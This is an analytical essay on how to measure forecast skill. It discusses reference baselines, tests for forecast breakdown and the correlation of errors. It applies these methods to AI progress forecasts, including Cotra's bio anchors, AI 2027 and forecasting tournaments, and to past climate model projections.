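A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who only equals the reference has 0%, and skill has no lower limit. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a lesson for weather forecasters, gives the example of a forecast that errs by 1.5 degrees when the reference errs by 2, which is a skill of 25%. A reference that gives each hurricane category a one-third probability scores 0.56 in both 2018 and 2026. Against that reference, NOAA's August forecast had a skill of 88% in 2026 and −111% in 2018. One season is far too little evidence to judge a forecaster by.

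### How a shifting baseline creates false skill

Suppose an event happens 10% of the time in one period and 50% of the time in an equally long second period. A forecaster says 10% throughout the first and 50% throughout the second, without ever telling which particular occasions are more likely to bring the event. The average Brier score is 0.09 in the first period and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 overall. The result looks better or worse depending on the reference:

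| Reference forecast | Reference score | Apparent skill |
|---|---|---|
| Each period's own frequency | 0.17 | 0% |
| The pooled frequency, 30% throughout | 0.21 | 19% |
| The old frequency, 10% throughout | 0.25 | 32% |

The 19% comes entirely from the difference between the periods. Each period's frequency is 20 percentage points from the pooled frequency, so using the pooled frequency adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected score, which is 19% of 0.21.

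Hamill and Juras (2006) illustrated the problem in *Measuring forecast skill* with two imaginary islands, one warmer than the other, where forecasters can do no better than state the local averages. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero. When they pooled the islands, the forecasts appeared skilful, and the apparent skill grew as the difference between the islands' climates increased. If the average temperatures are one standard deviation above zero on one island and one below on the other, the formula above gives an apparent skill of 47%.

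The effect can be large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US rain forecasts with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts on which random guessing should score zero. They got about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but only 0.28 when they scored places with similar rainfall together and averaged the results. Outdated climate normals cause the same problem over time. Barnston et al. (2010) attributed part of the skill of IRI's temperature forecasts to the warming trend.

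Pooling also gives more weight to periods when the outcome is more uncertain. In the example above, a forecaster with no skill in the first period and 40% skill in the second would have a pooled skill of 29%, even if each period's forecasts were compared with that period's own frequency. If the 40% came in the first period instead, the pooled skill would be 11%. The average of the two periods' skill is 20% in both cases.

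Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each set of conditions separately, or choosing events that are equally likely under all of them. Someone forecasting AI progress could follow the second suggestion by asking whether the next record-setting model will land above a trend line fitted on the day of the question. The chance should be close to 50% whether progress is fast or slow, as long as the line is up to date. Separate scoring needs more data, because smaller subsets give noisier scores.

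However, recognising a change early can be a skill. A forecaster who said 50% at the start of the second period, when everybody else still said 10%, knew something valuable. A fair reference forecast would use the frequency anyone could have calculated from the outcomes up to each day. It would start the second period near 10% and rise gradually, so the forecaster would earn credit for being early but none for repeating what had become obvious.

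### Choosing a reference for AI

Weather forecasters usually compare their forecasts with chance, the most recent observation or the long-term average, according to *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian research centre CAWCR. The long-term average is a poor baseline for AI because capability keeps rising. The main alternatives are the most recent observation, the old trend, a refitted trend and a crowd's median forecast.

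A real forecast shows how much the choice matters. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be about $17 billion a year later, as she recounted on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It was $30.4 billion, $13.4 billion more than she predicted. The survey she answered gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion and reports that many respondents expected it to double or triple.

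| Reference forecast | Predicted revenue | Error | Cotra's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last published value | $4.7 billion | $25.7 billion | 48% |
| Tripling from the published value | $14.1 billion | $16.3 billion | 18% |
| Median of the crowd | $16 billion | $14.4 billion | 7% |
| Tripling from the corrected value | $19.2 billion | $11.2 billion | −20% |

Cotra's forecast beats every reference forecast except the one that uses the corrected starting value. That comparison is unfair to her if she couldn't have known the value, but it suggests that a better starting value would have removed some of her error. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that grow by a percentage each year, changes the sizes of these skill scores but not their signs.

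Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend in the same way on whether the forecast is compared with an old or a refitted trend. Suppose the ECI's pace has risen from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, and a forecaster predicts a gain of 12 points over the next year. If the gain is 15.5, the forecaster misses by 3.5 points and the old trend by 7.2, for a skill of 51%. But a line fitted only to scores since the change might predict 14 and miss by 1.5, which gives the same forecaster a skill of −133%. Comparison with the old trend tests whether the forecaster noticed the change, while comparison with the refitted trend tests whether the forecaster knew more than recent scores could show. The second test works only if the window for refitting was fixed beforehand, because otherwise a critic can try several windows and keep the one that predicted best.

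Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022 about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. On the questions resolved so far, individual forecasters on average did no better than a reference forecast of no change or a continued trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the average individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat the trend. The comparison pools many slow-moving quantities and unlikely events with a few fast-moving AI benchmarks, so it doesn't establish which reference would be hardest to beat for AI alone.

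### Testing whether accuracy has changed

A run of bad forecasts may mean that a method has stopped working, or it may be bad luck. Economists have developed tests for this because relations among inflation, exchange rates and output often change. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance on the data used to fit the model. In simplified form, the test is

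t = √n × (average score on new data − average score on old data) / s

Here n is the number of new forecasts, and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The full test also allows for uncertainty about the old average and for errors that are correlated over time. If nothing had changed, t would exceed about 1.6 only 5% of the time. Giacomini and Rossi found a breakdown in forecasts of American inflation based on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. They linked it to changes in the volatility of inflation and in how the Federal Reserve set policy.

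Smaller declines in accuracy take more forecasts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average score of δ standard deviations, a forecaster needs roughly 6.2/δ² independent results. That is about 25 results for a rise of half a standard deviation and about 155 for a rise of a fifth. Even a doubling of the typical error takes more than 20 results to detect, because squared errors vary so much that a quadrupling of their average is hard to distinguish from chance. At the recent rate of ECI records, collecting that many results would take about three years.

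Comparing two methods raises another difficulty, because one may be better before a change and the other afterwards. If their advantages are equal and the periods equally long, the average difference is zero, even though only one method is now worth using. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, therefore follow the difference through time. Their fluctuation test calculates

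F = √m × (average difference in score over the last m forecasts) / s

for every possible stretch of m forecasts, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. It then checks whether F ever goes beyond a threshold. Because the test searches many stretches, the threshold has to be higher than for a single comparison. If m is half the record, it is about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96. By the same kind of calculation as before, detecting an advantage of half a standard deviation takes roughly 50 results in the stretch and 100 in the whole record. The test has no single correct m, and software by Krueger lets users choose anything from 10% to 90% of the record.

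Giacomini and Rossi's other test checks for a single permanent reversal, in which one method overtakes the other. They used both tests to compare exchange-rate models with a random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's and is therefore the same as the last-value reference. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) proposes a simpler alternative, which applies standard tests for structural breaks to the differences in score.

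Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that changes in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting ability to change. A trend line for AI capabilities can stay accurate after the causes of the trend change, for example if faster algorithmic progress makes up for slower compute growth. Errors may also grow while AI keeps improving at its old pace, if the tasks become too easy to measure it, as METR's have. Finding out whether a model failed because of its equations or its inputs requires rerunning it with the drivers' actual values, because forecast scores don't separate the two.

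### Problems particular to AI

The calculations above assume independent results, but AI questions tend to go right or wrong together. If n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are worth about four independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. Nobody has measured this correlation well for AI, but a value of 0.2 is not extreme for benchmarks that the same few developers try to beat with the same new models.

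Benchmarks also change while forecasts are open. The 2025 survey that Cotra answered, organised by the website AI Digest, included OSWorld, a test of computer use. Its designers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth rely on live web pages. Epoch AI first reported the year's best score as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. This revision increased the crowd's error from about 6 points to 13. For FrontierMath, the survey's starting value of 24% was OpenAI's own result for o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which had given o3 at most 18.7%. One question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it rates.

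Errors in percentage points also shrink as scores approach a benchmark's maximum, regardless of the forecaster's skill. The crowd expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and the result was 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it expected 62% and the result was 82%. The second miss is nearly three times as large in percentage points, but only about twice as large (1.03 against 0.55) on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A scale of this kind, or the ECI, which builds it in, is better for comparing skill across benchmarks.

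Forecasts of arrival dates are even harder to score, since some stay unresolved for decades and those that resolve early are a biased sample. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030, and that these probabilities are right. About three will arrive by the end of 2026, years before the forecaster's median date. Anyone who scored only those three would conclude that the forecaster's dates were far too late. Scoring all 20 milestones on the probability of arrival by each date that has passed avoids this error, because three arrivals out of 20 match the 15% forecast.

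Finally, each dated version of a revised forecast needs its own score. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance for ten months and 90% for the last two months before it happens, while another says 50% all year. On their last forecasts alone, the first person scores better, with 0.01 against 0.25. Averaged over the year, the first person scores worse, with 0.54 against 0.25, because the 20% forecast stood for ten months.

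In the 2025 survey, the crowd's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But o3 was announced while the survey was open. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined median was close to the result because these errors offset each other. Timing affects individual rankings too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall, but eighth among the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement.

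Sometimes it isn't clear which version of a forecast to grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The group can fairly say that its model did well, but readers who relied on the graph had a forecast that was much too fast.

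### The record of AI forecasts

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions it had asked in 2022. AI did better than most participants had expected on three benchmarks: MATH, which covers competition mathematics; MMLU, a broad test of knowledge; and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The forecasters had given the actual outcomes these probabilities:

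| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause, such as faster progress in language models generally, determined all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The table is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated this burst of progress, but much weaker evidence that they usually underestimate AI.

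Superforecasters and experts were sometimes too optimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so a good score on these questions doesn't help much in deciding whose risk estimates to trust.

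*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions out of 111. Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, much as opposite errors did in the FrontierMath median, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. The compute questions are a poor guide to the drivers of AI progress because some concerned supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations. Metaculus did only slightly better than chance in this tournament and worse than on its other questions.

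The 421 people who answered the 2025 survey were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly accurate:

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
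| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting values include o3, which some respondents had not seen. The crowd also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

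Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of these ranges that did contain it varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 77% over the seven measures. This average is close to 80%, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because each share only measures how many people were right about one outcome. More respondents would not increase the number of outcomes.

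By contrast, the AI Futures Project's own forecasts at first overestimated the pace of progress. It found that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, though OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Less than a year later, progress at Anthropic was faster than in almost all of the group's simulations.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd also judged his own March 2025 forecasts too slow. He chose which forecasts to include after the fact, so his survey is less reliable than a tournament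 with questions fixed in advance.

Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 will be a useful test, but they may be hard to score. She predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, which is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. She also predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, when the best score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year. Her prediction is so close to the trend that, whatever the result, it can show hardly any skill relative to a forecast that continues the trend. Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, so evaluating her prediction fairly would also require the old method.

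### Do the errors share a direction?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high, most clearly among superforecasters and in forecasts made before 2023. But people overestimated public concern about AI and growth in research papers, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue, though the evidence comes largely from a single year in which revenue grew nearly fivefold.

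Many of the errors may also have the same cause. If progress sped up in 2024 and again at Anthropic in 2026, most forecasts made before each change would be too low, however careful the forecasters were. A hundred such errors might reflect only two surprises. If forecasters generally underestimated AI, their forecasts would also be too low in years when the trend didn't change.

To show that forecast errors tend to fall in the same direction, researchers would need about 47 independent results if 70% of errors really fall on one side, and about 190 if only 60% do. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 questions a year and a correlation of 0.2 among them, collecting the equivalent of 47 independent results would take about 11 years. Questions from more varied fields, such as law, robotics and medicine, might reduce the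 correlation to 0.05, which would cut the time to less than five years. Researchers would have to fix the questions in advance, follow the same forecasters, and count questions that stay open or become impossible to resolve.

The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. Until then, a forecaster has reason to widen a forecast's range toward faster progress, but not to add a fixed correction. Raising the 2025 crowd's benchmark forecasts to make up for the 2022 misses would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, but it would have made the one for SWE-bench Verified worse and probably overshot on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

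## Separating wrong inputs from wrong models

A forecast can miss because compute or algorithms took an unexpected path, or because capability responded to them differently than the model assumed. To separate the two errors, an analyst puts the drivers' actual values into the old model and runs it again:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − rerun) + (rerun − outcome)

The first bracket is the error from the inputs. The second is the error that remains, which comes from the model and from chance.

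Suppose a forecaster expects physical compute to grow 3.6-fold in a year and algorithms to become 3.0 times as efficient, and predicts that the ECI will rise by 14 points, or about 13.5 points for each power of ten of effective compute. Physical compute then grows only 2.5-fold, algorithms improve as expected, and the ECI rises by 10 points. Effective compute has grown 7.5-fold, or 0.88 powers of ten, so the old model would have predicted a rise of 13.5 × 0.88 = 11.9 points. The wrong compute forecast accounts for 2.1 points of the 4-point error, leaving 1.9 unexplained. Scores ordinarily scatter by about 1.2 points, so an unexplained 1.9 points in a single year is little reason to rebuild the model.

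### Seventeen climate projections

Climate scientists can run this kind of test over decades. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with measured temperatures. Fourteen of the projections came from eleven research papers and three from the IPCC's first three reports. Each comparison runs from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

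They made the comparison in two ways. One was simply the warming per year. The other was the warming per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives it:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The factor 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, so the result is in degrees per doubling. Hausfather and colleagues counted only human influences on forcing, because a volcanic eruption changes forcing abruptly and temperature doesn't change in proportion. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the two included zero.

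Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on warming per year, and 14 on warming per unit of forcing. Five projections that had failed on warming per year passed once the researchers allowed for forcing, but one that had passed, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, now failed. It had predicted the temperature well with a climate that was too sensitive and a forcing that was too small. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, describes these as compensating errors in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019).

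The skill scores, measured against a forecast of no change, moved in both directions:

| Projection | Skill on warming per year | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 91% | 41% |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 83% | 83% |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 38% | 81% |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 48% | 79% |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 66% | 28% |
| IPCC, 1990 | 63% | 86% |

Average skill was 69% on both measures. Allowing for forcing improved the results for projections with poor inputs, but it revealed errors in several from the early 1970s, which had the same two errors as Mitchell's. Those models left out the delay caused by oceans absorbing heat, which made the response too strong, and every influence except CO₂, which made the forcing too weak. Some passes are also weak evidence. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection was consistent with observations on warming per unit of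 forcing, but its skill could have been anywhere from −11% to 94%.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen and colleagues published three climate scenarios in 1988. Scenario B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so it projected about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing.

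Part of that remainder comes from a mismatch in measurement rather than from the model. The modeled trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observed records use water temperature over the oceans. According to Hausfather and colleagues, this makes the modeled trends look about 7% too high, and correcting for it reduces the excess from 21% to about 13%. On a logarithmic scale, the inputs account for 55% of the original error and the mismatch for 17%. The remaining 28% comes from the model and from chance.

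The shortcut of dividing by forcing fails in Scenario C, which assumed drastic emissions cuts and roughly constant forcing after 2000. Temperature also depends on past forcing, so it can keep rising after forcing levels off, and dividing that warming by a tiny change in forcing exaggerates the response. The same model passed in Scenarios A and B, so the division caused its failure in C. An analyst could avoid the problem by running the original model with the real gas concentrations, but this takes more work and requires the code.

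The economist McKitrick (2020) objects that the results look more precise than they are. In his tests, temperature fluctuates around a trend while forcing wanders without returning to one, and regressing the first kind of series on the second can produce false precision. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the range for the observed response included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models' response. But as he acknowledges, his method discards much of the information about long-run effects, so it would have trouble detecting a real response. His objection weakens the evidence that the models' physics was right without providing evidence that it was wrong.

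McKitrick also removed the effects of El Niño and a volcanic eruption from the record. This lowered the observed trend since 1988 from 0.20°C to 0.15°C a decade, which made Scenario B look worse. AI forecasters can't make an equivalent adjustment, because nobody has a separate measure of luck in research.

The IPCC used the same two comparisons in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*. It took the projections from Hausfather and colleagues, so it endorsed their method but did not test it a second time.

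### How fast effective compute was expected to grow

The obvious AI forecasts to test in this way are Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 model, because both derived a date from explicit growth rates. Effective compute has grown much faster than either assumed, but accounts of the gap use different numbers:

| Yearly growth | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
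| Expected by Cotra and Davidson | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Expected in Davidson's interactive model | 2.0-fold | 1.24-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Actual, lower estimate | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Actual, higher estimate | About 4-fold | 3-fold | About 12-fold |

The comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The comparison of 2.5 with 12 bases the first number on the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which physical compute grows more slowly, and the second on a higher estimate of actual growth. The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, once for the total growth Cotra and Davidson expected and once for growth in physical compute alone. Measured in powers of ten, effective compute grew 1.9 times as fast as expected on Alexander's numbers and 2.7 times as fast on the second pair.

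Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than a general capability. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about a third of her error on algorithms, and the rest came from the study's rate. Alexander thinks the study's rate was too low because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which few gains were left. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

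### Was it one parameter?

Alexander argues that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. Algorithms account for 76% of the shortfall in effective compute growth using his numbers, and 56% using the settings of Davidson's interactive model.

The effect on the date depends on how far effective compute has to grow. Alexander gives the distance from 2020 as roughly twelve powers of ten. At constant rates, crossing it would take:

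| Growth rates | Effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress first saves 8.5 of the 9.9 years, while correcting it second saves 6.2, because faster growth saves less time once the wait is shorter. In either order, Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the largest error in Cotra's growth rates. This calculation is only a rough version of her model, in which growth slows over time. With constant 3.6-fold growth, the date would be about 2042, well before her median.

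Davidson's model is a harder case for Alexander. John Crox reran it in 2025 using Epoch AI's newer data, and also changed the estimate of how much AI research the AI systems of the time could automate. The milestone is AI capable of automating the whole economy:

| What Crox changed | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 2040 |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Present level of automation | 2032 |
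| Both | Late 2028 |

The new growth rates bring the date forward by between five and six years if they are applied before the new estimate of automation, but by only three or four if they are applied after it. Averaged over the two orders, they account for about 40% of the total change. Epoch AI's numbers alone bring the date only to late 2034, although Alexander describes the move to 2030 as their result.

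The other change came from a judgment rather than a measured input. Crox judged that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%, and admitted that this was hard to support with data. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Counting up from the 2024 systems lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This revised the model's target, as Kokotajlo did when he lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder.

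Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of his scenarios, which put the milestone in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. In the last two, he assumes slower growth in compute and algorithms because the data centres would otherwise become too expensive. The scenarios also differ in their estimates of automation, so the mean doesn't isolate the effect of the slowdown.

We don't yet know how wrong Davidson's model was, because the milestone hasn't arrived. If it arrives in late 2034, the wrong inputs will explain the whole error and the original requirement will look right. If it arrives in late 2028, they will explain about half the error. Alexander judges success by agreement with current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

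*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a related objection to his verdict on Cotra, arguing that estimating the compute AGI requires was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong. Alexander answers critics of her compute estimates by saying that the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. But the average of her estimates could still be wrong by several powers of ten. At 10.7-fold annual growth, each power of ten moves the date by about a year, compared with 1.8 years at the growth she expected, so the compute requirement now matters less than it did in 2020.

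In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky recommends reading Cotra's report as a way to bound the date. If it is read that way, it is fair to judge the report by whether its range was wide enough. Alexander notes that the report gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecast. He cites Marius Hobbhahn, who had criticised the model for using single values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices. A range for each would have allowed for much earlier dates.

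### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project tests *AI 2027* by estimating the pace of real progress relative to the scenario:

pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change took

For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and reached $500 billion in October. Counting from April, the rise took six months instead of two, so the pace was about 33% of the scenario's.

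Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 65%. It first averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group didn't want compute, the subject of seven predictions, to dominate the result, because most of its uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute will bring.

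That choice of average hides the difference between the compute predictions and the rest. Compute growth was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training runs. If the seven compute predictions had averaged exactly 100%, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged 53%. The scenario's main error for 2025 would then have been overestimating what compute would produce, rather than how much of it companies would have.

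Some of the apparent slowness came from a new estimate of the starting point. *AI 2027* came out before METR published a trial that found AI tools slowed programmers down. In comments on the grading, the AI Futures Project says that AI's contribution in late 2025 was about what the project had originally thought it was in early 2025. Suppose forecasters expect AI to speed up research by 10% at the start of a year and 20% at the end, and later decide that the true figures were 5% and 10%. The speed-up doubled, as they predicted, but if they compare the final 10% with their original starting value, they will measure no progress.

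In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures and which average it used. Part of the rise may reflect a change in the questions, because the group dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. It also named public concern about AI as its largest error. Public concern is fair to grade in a scenario, but it has little bearing on how soon AI will automate coding.

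A scenario isn't quite a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Even if a median is perfectly calibrated, progress should be slower than it half the time, so one year at 65% of the scenario's pace would not by itself show that Kokotajlo was biased.

### Why a pace can't simply be extended

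In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. A simple forecast divides that time by the pace:

| Pace | Months after April 2025 | AI takes over coding |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

This calculation assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, which requires every driver to stay on its present course relative to the scenario. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect that, because it thinks growth in training compute and research staff will slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the forecasters set their newer model to reproduce those dates and then added the slowdown, the period ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

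A driver can also get ahead of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. With the growth rates used earlier for compute and algorithms, that would require software progress about 2.5 times as fast as before. On these rough numbers, the driver that looked furthest behind in early 2026 was ahead of schedule at one company by the autumn. A forecaster who had divided all the remaining time by 0.65 could not have accounted for this change in a single driver.

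Checking each driver of a forecast matters more than giving the forecast a single grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to skew the grading later. But an "on track" rating doesn't show whether the essay was right about the inputs, about how capabilities respond to them, or both. Nathan Delisle's earlier audit checked the essay's growth rate for each driver separately, which is what someone revising the essay's AGI date would need.

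### Circular inputs and cancelling errors

Climate scientists can calculate most of the forcing from measured gas concentrations, without using the temperatures they want to explain. The cooling effect of particles is uncertain, so Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 estimates of past forcing. AI researchers have a harder problem because they usually infer algorithmic progress from the capability that compute doesn't explain.

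Putting that estimate back into a capability model guarantees a good fit. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two LLaMA-based responses of 0.46 and 0.28 units gave algorithmic progress of 3.1-fold and 18-fold a year. Rerunning the model with either pair, in powers of ten, simply returns the frontier's 0.55 units a year:

0.46 × (0.70 + 0.50) = 0.55 and 0.28 × (0.70 + 1.26) = 0.55

At least one of the two pairs must have the wrong response, and they imply very different dates for Cotra's milestone. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 18-fold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^12 in 6.6 years, which puts AGI in the second half of 2026. Before the rerun can test the response, an analyst needs a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, such as one from experiments that train models with old and new methods.

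The boundary between inputs and model is also partly a choice. In Davidson's model, software improves as researchers and experimental compute increase, and each doubling of those inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To get threefold progress a year, Crox treated the mistake as a wrong input, keeping the 1.25 and raising input growth to 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He could instead have treated it as a wrong model, keeping the old input growth and making the response about five times as strong.

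Evidence on the inputs can show whether the inputs or the model were wrong. With OpenAI's growth rates and the weights in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix, the combined input of compute and staff grows by 5^0.33 × 1.6^0.67, or about 2.3-fold a year. That is close to Crox's setting, so he was probably right to change the inputs, at least for a company like OpenAI.

An AI forecast can also be right because two errors cancel, as Mitchell's was. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone to need 3.3 more powers of ten of effective compute and expects effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, so they predict the milestone in six years. Effective compute instead grows tenfold a year, but the milestone needs six powers of ten, so it still arrives in six years. Rerunning the model with the actual growth rate would have given 3.3 years. Anyone who trusted the model because the date was right would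 predict the next milestone far too early.

Intermediate results can expose such errors sooner, but only if the forecaster has said how those results relate to the milestone. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match human workers, because they disagree about how much benchmarks mean. Even if both predicted the scores accurately, that would not settle their disagreement.

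### What to keep for a later test

Hausfather and colleagues could include an early paper only if it gave both a temperature path and future CO₂ concentrations. For some models, they had to read the forcing off published graphs. AI forecasters can spare later analysts that work by archiving a few things with each forecast:

- **The drivers' paths.** The file should give a value for every driver in every year, with its units, its reference year and the edition of the data. "Effective compute grows tenfold" isn't enough, since an analyst has to know how much of the growth comes from chips and how much from algorithms.
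- **The working model.** This means the code, the parameter ranges and the random seed, so that someone else can reproduce the original date before changing anything. It should be clear which quantities the forecaster entered and which the model calculated.
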